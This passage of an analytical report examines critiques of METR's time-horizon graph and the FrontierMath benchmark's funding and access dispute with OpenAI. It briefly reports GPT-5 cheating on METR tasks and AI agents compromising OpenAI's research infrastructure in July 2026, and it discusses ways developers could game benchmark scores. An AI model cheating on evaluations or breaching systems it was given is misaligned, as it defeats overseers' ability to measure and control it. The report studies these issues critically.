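METR's main reply is that horizons in other fields show similar exponential growth, though at different levels. The critic answered in Transformer that the benchmarks used in those fields had the same faults: annotators had guessed many of the human times, the tasks were just as unrealistic, and the leading companies were "aggressively fine-tuning for all of them". The last point is the most damaging, because fine-tuning could affect the trend as well as the level. If companies train harder every year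 on automatically marked tasks, horizons on such tasks will grow faster than the ability to do other work. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned for much the same reason that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their agents did on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best model on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

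Naam reconstructed his 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so it is not a METR measurement. METR's own best figure in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and 80% horizons are much shorter. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% one. Much of the 133-fold gap therefore comes from the reconstruction. The remaining difference is probably still large, and it is consistent with METR's own findings about messy work.

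### Human times, long tasks and the 2026 reanalyses

METR had little data on how long its tasks take people. About four attempts per task is few given how much people's times vary, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. Barry estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four.

The original test also had few medium-length tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted six between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and suggested that a company could raise its models' horizons by training on such contests. METR added 73 tasks in January 2026 and more than doubled the number of the longest ones. The new selection raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR said that most estimates stayed within the earlier intervals,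 but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical study of METR's data, points out that the old and new versions share 155 tasks and are not independent replications.

Barry's analysis for METR shows how much the strongest models' time horizons depend on the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. A logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower, which makes it fall to 50% at a longer task length. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all of those tasks, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Leaving out the public tasks cut its 50% horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours, mostly because of the five AI research problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry took the drop as a sign of how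 much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Errors in the human times also inflate the highest horizons, because the tasks that look longest are often those whose length METR has overestimated. Barry's correction reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by roughly 25% to 40% under METR's usual curve, though he was very unsure of it. Almost all of his variations gave horizons within the published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. He concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of statistics.

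ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if two people finish a task and three give up, its recorded length leaves out the three who would have needed longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of this analysis. This is because if every task took twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same.

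That reassurance only covers errors that affect short and long tasks alike. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, as METR assumes. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data instead of assuming it. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, models' horizons passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the growth in those two years was less impressive than it looked on the chart, and the growth since then is more impressive. Their curves predicted held-out results better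 than METR's did, but Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Another uneven error could come from how METR assigned its testers. If the strongest people took the hardest tasks, those tasks would seem shorter relative to the easy ones than they really are, and METR would be understating the growth in the time horizon. ErnestScribbler could not check this with the public data and has asked METR for the records.

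## Has the time-horizon graph sped up AI development?

METR designed the time horizon to warn of AI systems that can do AI research. Critics argue that the graph has instead helped bring such systems closer by giving companies something to compete on and investors a reason to spend. The evidence that it influenced investors is better than the evidence that it changed companies' plans, but neither is strong.

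### A number that rises with danger

METR's founder, Barnes, explained in *METR Updates & Research Directions* (2024) that METR wanted a measurement on which a higher score means a more dangerous model. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, says the danger is that progress might become extremely fast if AI systems did most of the work of improving AI. One organisation could then gain enormous power, and a company's reasons for thinking its model safe could stop being true before anyone noticed.

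If more dangerous models score higher on a benchmark, companies that compete to raise their scores are competing to build more dangerous models. One critic found METR's measurements helpful for forecasting but called the time horizon roughly the last benchmark they wanted AI companies to optimise, because it rewards long autonomous work on the tasks most relevant to self-improving AI. The critic assumed that companies already ran similar tests in private, but worried that a famous public graph makes it easy to compare companies on this ability and so gives each of them a reason to come first.

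The graph is famous. Transformer quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said that METR's benchmark introduced many people to the argument that AI will matter a great deal. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes days when the whole tech world seems to be waiting for the next update.

### Sequoia's forecast and Moore's law

The fullest case against the graph is *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote one of the tasks in METR's suite and is now less proud of having done so. The author looked at who cites the graph and what they use it for. The main example is a January 2026 investment essay in which Sequoia Capital used METR's seven-month doubling time to forecast that agents would reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's work by 2034 and a century's work by 2037. The author argues that because venture capitalists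 tend to follow each other, Sequoia's endorsement has probably brought more money into AI.

The press coverage in the essay is more mixed. An article in *The Atlantic* used the graph as evidence that AI is not a financial bubble. Kevin Roose wrote in *The New York Times* that optimists cited it to show that AGI was close, while people worried about safety cited it as a sign of approaching catastrophe. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, probably at least half joking, called the graph a "load bearing institution" for the world's stock markets.

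None of this shows that anyone invested because of the graph. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that it has influenced large investments, but acknowledges having no first-hand knowledge of boardroom discussions. Sequoia had other reasons for optimism. A year earlier it had called reasoning models the most important new frontier, it thought coding agents had improved sharply in the previous few weeks, and it thanked researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic for reading drafts. The exact growth rate evidently mattered little to Sequoia's argument, since it used METR's slowest doubling time even though METR's first paper had noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

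The graph did, however, give Sequoia dates that people can plan around. Sequoia estimated that current agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes. If that time doubles every seven months, it would reach eight hours after four doublings, in spring 2028. The firm told startup founders that "the ambitious version of your roadmap just became the realistic one." A founder who believes this can start building a product that relies on agents that don't exist yet, and the product's customers will later pay AI companies to run those agents.

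The critic compares this with Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said in 2000 that his forecast had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy." Chip companies expected their rivals to keep up with his forecast, so they invested enough to do the same. If METR's graph works the same way, it could speed up AI even if no company ever trained a model on METR's tasks.

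A forecast that makes investors more confident could affect the time-horizon trend, because somebody has to decide to pay for the computing power used to train models. One reader objected that AI progress follows scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its size, training data and computing power, and that these laws don't depend on anyone's will. Rein, however, told AXRP that he regards the trend as closer to an economic model than to a benchmark result, since it comes from firms that compete to train better models with the resources they can get.

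A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the time-horizon graph gives engineers much less to plan with than Moore's law did. A new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and designs from different suppliers, and Moore's law gave these companies a shared timetable, so each could prepare its part in advance. A 40-hour time horizon has no equivalent set of parts to order. A developer can't measure a model's horizon until it has trained at least an early version, and even then the estimate may be wrong by a factor of two. The graph can still make people more confident and more afraid of falling behind.

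METR published the graph on 19 March 2025, so it can't explain any of the growth before then, including the faster growth that began around 2024. It could have had a modest effect since then that nobody would be able to see in the data. If extra investment made AI progress 5% faster for a year, it would bring progress forward by 0.6 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would raise a 24-hour horizon to 27 hours, a difference far smaller than METR's margin of error.

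### What METR says in its defence

A METR researcher, speaking personally, has accepted that publicising such a measure during a boom creates some hype, but thinks the benefits are much larger. AI companies were already aiming for self-improving AI and believed it might be possible within a few years, but the public did not believe this. The public therefore learned more from the graph than the companies did, and people could use it to inform policymakers or to help companies decide what precautions to take.

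An employee of a leading AI company agreed that the graph had little influence there. They said outsiders exaggerate how much companies care about benchmarks, since most of a company's hundreds of millions of users have never heard of them. According to the employee, the company does care about long tasks, especially AI research tasks, but METR's benchmark "has nothing to do with it". This is first-hand evidence about motives, though it comes from one person with an interest in the answer.

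Neither reply deals with investors. They don't choose an AI company the way an ordinary user does, and most of them know less than the companies' own researchers. If investors learned something from the graph that the companies already knew, the graph could have increased spending without changing any researcher's mind. This is the most plausible way the graph could have sped up AI development.

METR made several choices that discourage competition. It did not colour the models on the graph by company or publish a leaderboard. It discussed risks in several parts of the original paper and later added caveats and follow-up studies. It also keeps most of the tasks private, though mainly to protect the accuracy of the test. Other people can still use METR's numbers to rank models. For example, *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, compares one model's time horizon of 390 minutes with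 another's 394.

The METR researcher also considered publishing less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark, but found none of these appealing for now. The researcher reasoned partly that more autonomous models had misbehaved less than expected, so a little extra progress was unlikely to be dangerous soon. When the researcher wrote this, models could do tasks of a couple of hours. The argument is less reassuring after July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

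### The signs to look for

The METR researcher listed what people would see if the graph's main effect were to drive investment in self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models more agentic. Business customers would choose models by their time horizons. Leaked or published plans would show companies aiming for, say, a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. This test is useful but demanding, because the graph could speed up AI somewhat without being a main cause of investment.

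There is no public evidence of the first sign. The nearest thing to the second is OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026), a report that encourages countries to make more use of AI. It states that the length of tasks AI can perform has doubled roughly every seven months, the same figure as in METR's first paper, and that progress doesn't appear to be slowing. OpenAI was using the trend to promote its industry, but this can persuade customers even if they don't compare models by time horizon.

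OpenAI's research goals come closest to the third sign. In autumn 2025 the company set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It now says it has met that goal, and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern goal was therefore a target for AI research ability, with a deadline, expressed partly in human working time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also said he expected AI to handle tasks lasting days in 2026.

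OpenAI now also groups its agents' success rates on internal tasks by the estimated time a person would need. In its September report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI published a sequel in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those involving complex code for running models.

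These figures resemble METR's, but METR may not have inspired them. People were sorting AI tasks by how long they took humans before the graph existed. In its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that take experts at least a few hours, and Cybench ranked its hacking challenges by how quickly human teams had solved them. Managers also naturally think this way, since anyone who delegates work wants to know whether an assistant can be left alone for an hour or a week. OpenAI's September report doesn't mention METR, and it takes its categories of research work from Epoch AI. The November report lists an "OpenAI ECI", apparently named after the Epoch Capabilities Index, among its measures of output.

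OpenAI's choice of numbers is even harder to explain as an attempt to compete on METR's graph. OpenAI reported 46% success on tasks of two to four hours in the same week that Kinniment and colleagues estimated the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours. A company competing on time horizons would hardly draw attention to its own, much lower figure. Naam points out that Google has started to publish similar internal data and urges Anthropic to do the same. If METR's graph encouraged OpenAI and Google to report their results this way, it also gave the public a more sober picture of what AI can do.

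OpenAI and METR probably share a way of thinking that the graph made more popular. OpenAI wanted to automate AI research for its own reasons, and nothing it has published suggests that it would have chosen a different goal without METR. Progress has been faster since 2025, after the graph came out, but that timing alone doesn't show that the graph caused it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI itself probably caused much of that acceleration, although METR had no decisive evidence.

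### How a developer could raise its score

A developer could also raise a model's time horizon without making it much better at long tasks in general. METR published a description of every task in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks in the original test, and listed them in order of human working time. *How to game the METR plot*, written by the pseudonymous shash42 in December 2025, counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's test, the range that leading models passed through during 2025. Most HCAST tasks of about that length were hacking contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could write or buy similar tasks and train on them.

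Longer tasks were scarce too. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. With so few long tasks, a few extra successes can change the measured time horizon a lot. One of shash42's readers noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks overall and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus had roughly twice the time horizon. The original test had 170 tasks, so a difference of five percentage points is equivalent to eight or nine tasks. METR gives similar tasks less weight, which would reduce the benefit of practising on one narrow type.

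This could happen by accident. Transformer reports that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which developers may collect with the rest of the web. It could also happen because companies want better products. Shash42 doesn't accuse any company of training for the graph, but points out that OpenAI has openly worked on programming and security skills for its Codex coding agents. OpenAI can sell those skills, so it would have trained them whether or not METR measured them. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell deliberate gaming from ordinary product development.

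No public evidence shows that a company deliberately gamed METR's time-horizon measure. The most suspicious result is that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is much shorter when the public tasks are excluded, but Anthropic denied training on the problems that account for most of the drop. Other results suggest that gaming is either rare or difficult. *AGI Progress Journal* notes that a newer model with a much higher score on Terminal-Bench, a test of technical work, did no better than GPT-5.2 on METR's measure. If its developer was trying to improve its result on that measure, the attempt failed. Special agent software doesn't seem to help much either. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR found no significant difference when it replaced its standard software with the companies' own coding tools, Codex and Claude Code.

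Models sometimes cheat without any encouragement from their developers. METR's *June-August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that automated monitoring caught many cases of GPT-5 cheating. METR rescores such runs when it notices them, but it has no comparable way to correct for training on tasks like those in its benchmark. An inflated horizon could attract as much investment as an accurate one.

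### Using the graph to reduce risk

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Barnes said that before companies train a larger model, they should measure their best existing models to estimate how far those are from being dangerous, check which precautions will be ready in time, and only then decide how big the next model should be. She thinks testing just before release comes too late, because by then the company has paid for the model, its staff want to use it and someone could steal it. A measure that rises predictably is well suited to decisions about the size of the next model.

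METR has used the time horizon to assess the risk from new models. When it assessed GPT-5.1, it extrapolated the time-horizon trend aggressively over six months and concluded that further development would pose little risk of the kinds it had considered. When METR assessed GPT-5 earlier, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which gave METR information the public could not have obtained and made it more confident in its results. But both assessments reassured the company, so they don't show that a worrying time horizon would make a company slow down.

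Governments have at least seen the graph. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review written for governments. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, has cited METR's findings to argue for stronger safeguards. The graph has also helped forecasters warn the public, for example in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about a rapid and dangerous AI take-off. Laws or company precautions that depend on a time horizon are harder to find.

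OpenAI's restrictions in 2026 had causes other than the time-horizon graph. The company paused training in July because its agents had already done damage. In August it moved its Astra model to more secure systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. A capability evaluation may well have prompted the move, but it would have tested for one specific danger rather than general skill at long tasks.

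Rein told AXRP that METR would become much more concerned at a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, because companies might then be able to delegate weeks of research to AI. He called this a rough guide and had become less sure of it after a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20%. At the growth rate METR reported in November 2026, the best public models will pass 40 hours in about two months. No major AI company has publicly said what it would do differently at that point.

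## FrontierMath: OpenAI's funding, its access and what contributors were told

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. METR keeps most of its time-horizon tasks away from AI companies, and many people, including most of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems, assumed that Epoch did the same. In January 2025 the mathematicians learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned the problems and could read most of the solutions. OpenAI had promised not to train on them. The dispute that followed was partly about honesty and partly about what a developer can gain from a benchmark without training on it.

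### Research problems with answers a computer can check

Epoch AI wanted problems hard enough to test the limits of leading models, which at first solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

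According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason and run Python programs using up to a million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. A computer compares this with the correct answer and awards one point or none, so nobody has to read the reasoning.

Marking is therefore easy and objective, but most professional mathematicians write proofs, not numbers. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post by a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, argues that it is surprisingly hard to write a creative problem whose answer is a number. Many such problems need only a familiar idea and careful calculation. A FrontierMath contributor replied that the problems vary greatly in how easily a model can guess the answer. Epoch AI's *New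 record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the Tier 4 problems, said models had solved both, but by numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

The automatic marking also makes such problems convenient for reinforcement learning.

### From the commission to the apology

Epoch AI approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Scientific American reports that in September 2024 Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, who had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics. He became the project's lead mathematician. Epoch paid contributors roughly $300 to $1,000 a problem.

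On 7 November 2024 Epoch published a paper introducing the benchmark. The paper's first four versions did not mention OpenAI. Epoch's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch had asked before the launch, but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December.

OpenAI said that day that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, while no other model had solved much more than 2%. A few hours before the broadcast, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper, with a sentence thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch still didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions.

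In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained in a post that contributors had been working for OpenAI without knowing it. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, identifies the writer as an Epoch contractor. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply and said OpenAI could see much of the benchmark. Epoch published a fuller clarification later that month.

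### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI owned all 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. Without that permission, rival companies couldn't use the problems in their own research.

Epoch's first statements about a hold-out set were confusing. Besiroglu wrote as if there was already a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, while Glazer wrote in the same week that Epoch was still developing one. Epoch then clarified that it was finishing a set of 50 problems, which OpenAI would also own, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced o3's score in December, Epoch had no finished hold-out set to check it with.

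Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, from early 2026, gives exact numbers, leaving out the few problems that anyone can read:

| Part of the benchmark | Problems | Questions OpenAI could see | Solutions OpenAI could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The economist Paul Romer objected that a hold-out set is a sham if the company can read the questions. He points out in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve them. He is right that such a set doesn't protect against a company determined to cheat. It does protect against carelessness, because a company can't accidentally train on solutions it never had. Epoch dealt with most of Romer's objection in Tier 4 by withholding 20 questions as well as their solutions.

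Even that protection is incomplete, because Epoch has to send a model the questions to test it, and the model usually runs on its developer's computers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch ran a DeepSeek model on another company's servers for data security. Epoch could do this because DeepSeek releases its models for others to run, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release their best ones.

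OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal. Several people urged Epoch to get it in writing, and one offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. A mathematician who had contributed problems said a written promise would be little more reassuring, since nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it, and developers sometimes train on data without noticing. A written agreement would mainly have helped if an employee later revealed a breach, because OpenAI would then have faced a legal claim as well as embarrassment.

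### Secrecy towards the mathematicians

Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told to handle the problems carefully, for example by not discussing them over email. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that these agreements covered only the problems and that, according to the LessWrong post, most contributors believed only Epoch would use their work. While contributors took these precautions to prevent leaks, Epoch was giving the problems to OpenAI, which later announced the record score.

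Besiroglu accepted the complaint. He said that Epoch should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians, that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI, and that it had told some but not all contributors that an AI company was paying. But Epoch conceded in the clarification that the contract would have let it tell all of them this. OpenAI's terms therefore don't explain why many contributors didn't know that a company was involved.

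One critic suspected that Epoch kept quiet because some mathematicians would have refused to take part. Someone more sympathetic suggested that the staff who recruited the mathematicians might not have known the terms of the contract. Public information doesn't show which is right. Either way, contributors lost the chance to refuse or to ask for more money, since people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than from a company like OpenAI. Epoch hasn't said why OpenAI wanted the arrangement to stay private until the day it announced a record result.

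### Doubts about the 25%

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted to know how much the company had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Meyer had asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3 but had received no answer when the article was published.

Glazer personally thought that the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its results, but he added that Epoch couldn't vouch for them until it had run its own test. Romer called this naive. He argued that a lie ends a career in science, but a technology company may need to mislead people only long enough to get ahead of its rivals. Nat McAleese of OpenAI gave the firmest denial, writing on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3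 "at all". The timing makes this plausible, because OpenAI could have had the problems for only a few months before it announced o3.

Epoch published its own result for the released version of o3 on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*), while the smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%. About two months earlier, o3-mini had shown a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's.

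Epoch suggested several explanations. OpenAI might have used better software around the model or given it more computing power, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had shown in December, as ARC Prize's tests had found. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had disclosed the extra computing during the broadcast, saying that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The article calls that figure an upper bound and says OpenAI's published results also included a lower one.

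Extra computing can easily produce a gap of this size. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 27% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 on a single try, but 49% at least once in 16 tries. A developer doesn't get all of that gain, because it has to choose among the 16 answers without knowing which is right. Still, a company that can run many attempts and choose well among them can raise its score substantially without having seen any of the problems. Glazer later read the reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run of o3-mini. It was extremely long, and the model did a fairly good job of catching and correcting its own mistakes. That looks like real problem-solving, but it used a high-computing setting that OpenAI didn't offer to customers.

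OpenAI's 25% was probably an honest measurement of the December version, which the public couldn't buy. Epoch never had that version to test, so its 10% neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's figure.

### Scores on visible and hidden problems

Romer predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer independently assess o3, but Epoch did test the released model. For later models, Epoch has also compared scores on the problems OpenAI could see with scores on the rest. The figures for GPT-5 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and combine two runs. In Tiers 1 to 3, "hidden" means that OpenAI had the question but not the solution.

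| Model | Part of the benchmark | Visible problems solved | Hidden problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Memorised answers would produce the opposite result. The most likely reason is that those problems happened to be easier. Epoch could check this by making the same comparison for a Google or Anthropic model, whose developer had seen neither set of problems. If that model showed the same gap, access would not explain it.

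GPT-5.4 Pro's result on Tiers 1 to 3 is in the opposite direction, but Epoch AI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. With only 53 hidden solutions, a gap would have to be about 15 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI's models hadn't memorised a large part of the benchmark, but it could easily miss a boost of five points.

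Epoch's record of corrections contains a little more evidence. A misprint in one of the public sample problems made its published answer wrong for the question as printed. Several models gave the correct answer to the misprinted question. They must have worked it out, since a model that had memorised the published answer would have repeated it.

### What access is worth without training on the problems

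Most critics didn't think OpenAI would break its promise. They thought the promise covered too little.

OpenAI could still have used the problems to choose between draft models. Suppose it had two drafts that each solved about a quarter of problems like these. On the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, a difference of about eight percentage points between the drafts would stand out from chance, but on the ten public samples from Tiers 1 to 3 the difference would have to be nearly 40 points. Epoch could test both drafts for OpenAI, but a developer may want to compare dozens of small experimental models in a week, and for that it needs direct access to the problems. One critic argued that most of a benchmark's value lies in such comparisons, because a score for the finished model comes too late to change it.

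The company could also adjust how the model runs, by trying different tools, longer reasoning or different ways of choosing between several answers, and keeping whatever works best on research mathematics. The gap between 11% and 32% for o3-mini shows how much may depend on such choices, though it doesn't show that OpenAI used FrontierMath to make them. Its staff could learn just as much by reading the model's failed attempts. If a model keeps failing problems that depend on an obscure theorem, they can buy or write similar practice problems. With a full solution to compare, they can find the step where the model went wrong, or check whether an automatic grader of reasoning recognises a sound argument. None of this involves adding FrontierMath problems to the training data.

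A hold-out set can't detect most of these uses, just as it can't detect training on similar tasks. Only the part of a gain that came from luck would disappear on the hidden problems. If ten drafts would each solve a quarter of such problems on average, the luckiest would score about 29% on 237 problems and about 25% on new ones. The hold-out set, with 53 hidden solutions, is far too small to detect that four-point drop.

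McAleese's statement went further than the verbal promise, since guiding a model's development would include choosing between draft versions of it. But the statement covered only o1 and o3, and OpenAI has had access to the problems for every model since.

How much of an advantage this gave OpenAI depends on how hard it would have been to get similar problems elsewhere. One outsider estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make, which any leading AI company could afford, and rivals could have hired their own mathematicians. Critics replied that carefully checked problems of this difficulty are much scarcer than ordinary training data. That was probably true in 2024, but mainly because few people had organised the work, and OpenAI paid Epoch to do it. If Epoch had refused, OpenAI could have commissioned similar problems from someone else. They would have arrived a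 few months later and might have been less well made, and the public would have had no independent scores.

### Contributors worried about AI risk

Some of the mathematicians cared about AI safety and would not have taken part had they known who was paying. Critics argued that these people probably thought they were helping to build a warning sign, and had instead given a leading developer a new number to raise. This complaint would stand even if OpenAI had reported every score honestly. (Besiroglu and other Epoch staff added to such worries in 2025 when they left to found Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI developers.)

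Epoch answered that it had always presented FrontierMath as a tool for evaluation, and that OpenAI supported the hold-out set. It had not described FrontierMath as a safety project. Some people who disliked the secrecy still thought the benchmark did more good than harm, because the world needed to know how fast AI was improving at mathematics. One of them doubted that access mattered much, because companies already had so many hard problems to train on.

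*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues against the benefit of a mathematics benchmark. Its author can see how a test of a specific danger might lead to precautions, but says mathematics in general isn't closely tied to any particular risk. In the author's view, a mathematics benchmark probably speeds up progress by giving developers something to improve on, and it is unclear what a high score would lead anyone else to do.

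The author also thought the public could learn very little from the scores. Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, had been shocked by o3's 25% and expected the model to "crush" the Mathematical Olympiad. Yet when the author tried o3-mini in OpenAI's ordinary chat product, it did worse on school competition problems than the author had in ninth grade, although OpenAI had reported 32% for it on FrontierMath. The author thought that if Glazer couldn't tell what 25% meant, politicians were unlikely to. Few mathematicians had looked closely at the published samples either. The first contained a formula that made no sense, and it had been online for four months before the author reported it.

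Part of the mismatch came from the extra computing power behind OpenAI's scores, as the author acknowledged in a later edit. The rest is a fair criticism of FrontierMath as a warning. It drew attention to progress that turned out to be real, but people who saw the 25% score had no good way to tell from it how a model could help or harm them.

### Tier 4 and the rise to 97.6%

By April 2025 o4-mini could solve around a fifth of the problems, and Glazer moved on to a harder tier, which OpenAI had also commissioned. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote 50 problems that resembled short research projects, and Epoch thought AI might not solve some of them for decades. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored 2%, though connection errors affected eight of its 48 attempts, according to Epoch. Before Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro that autumn, the models it had tested had together solved only eight of the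 48 private problems. The table shows selected results from the GPT-5 Pro test onwards.

| When | System | Tier 4 score | Had its developer seen any of the private problems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Yes, 28 of 48 |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | No |
| January 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Yes, 28 of 48 |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Yes, 28 of 48 |
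| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | No |
| June 2026, corrected version | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 88% | No |
| September 2026, corrected version | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Yes, some |

Google's arrangement for testing its system, a set of AI agents for mathematical research, was the reverse of OpenAI's. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch staff typed the problems in themselves and collected the answers, and that Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The result isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Epoch usually limits how much a model can write and Google's system had no such limit.

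A good deal of the jump from 48% to 88% in about a month came from Epoch's corrections to the benchmark. Epoch began using AI to look for mistakes in May 2026, and on 12 June it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If each of those 19 faults had lost models a point, the highest score a model could fairly have earned on the original 50 problems was 62%. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, points out that companies had been claiming records on a test with errors in about two in five of its questions. The errors went unnoticed for so long partly because almost nobody could read the problems, which is a drawback of keeping a benchmark private.

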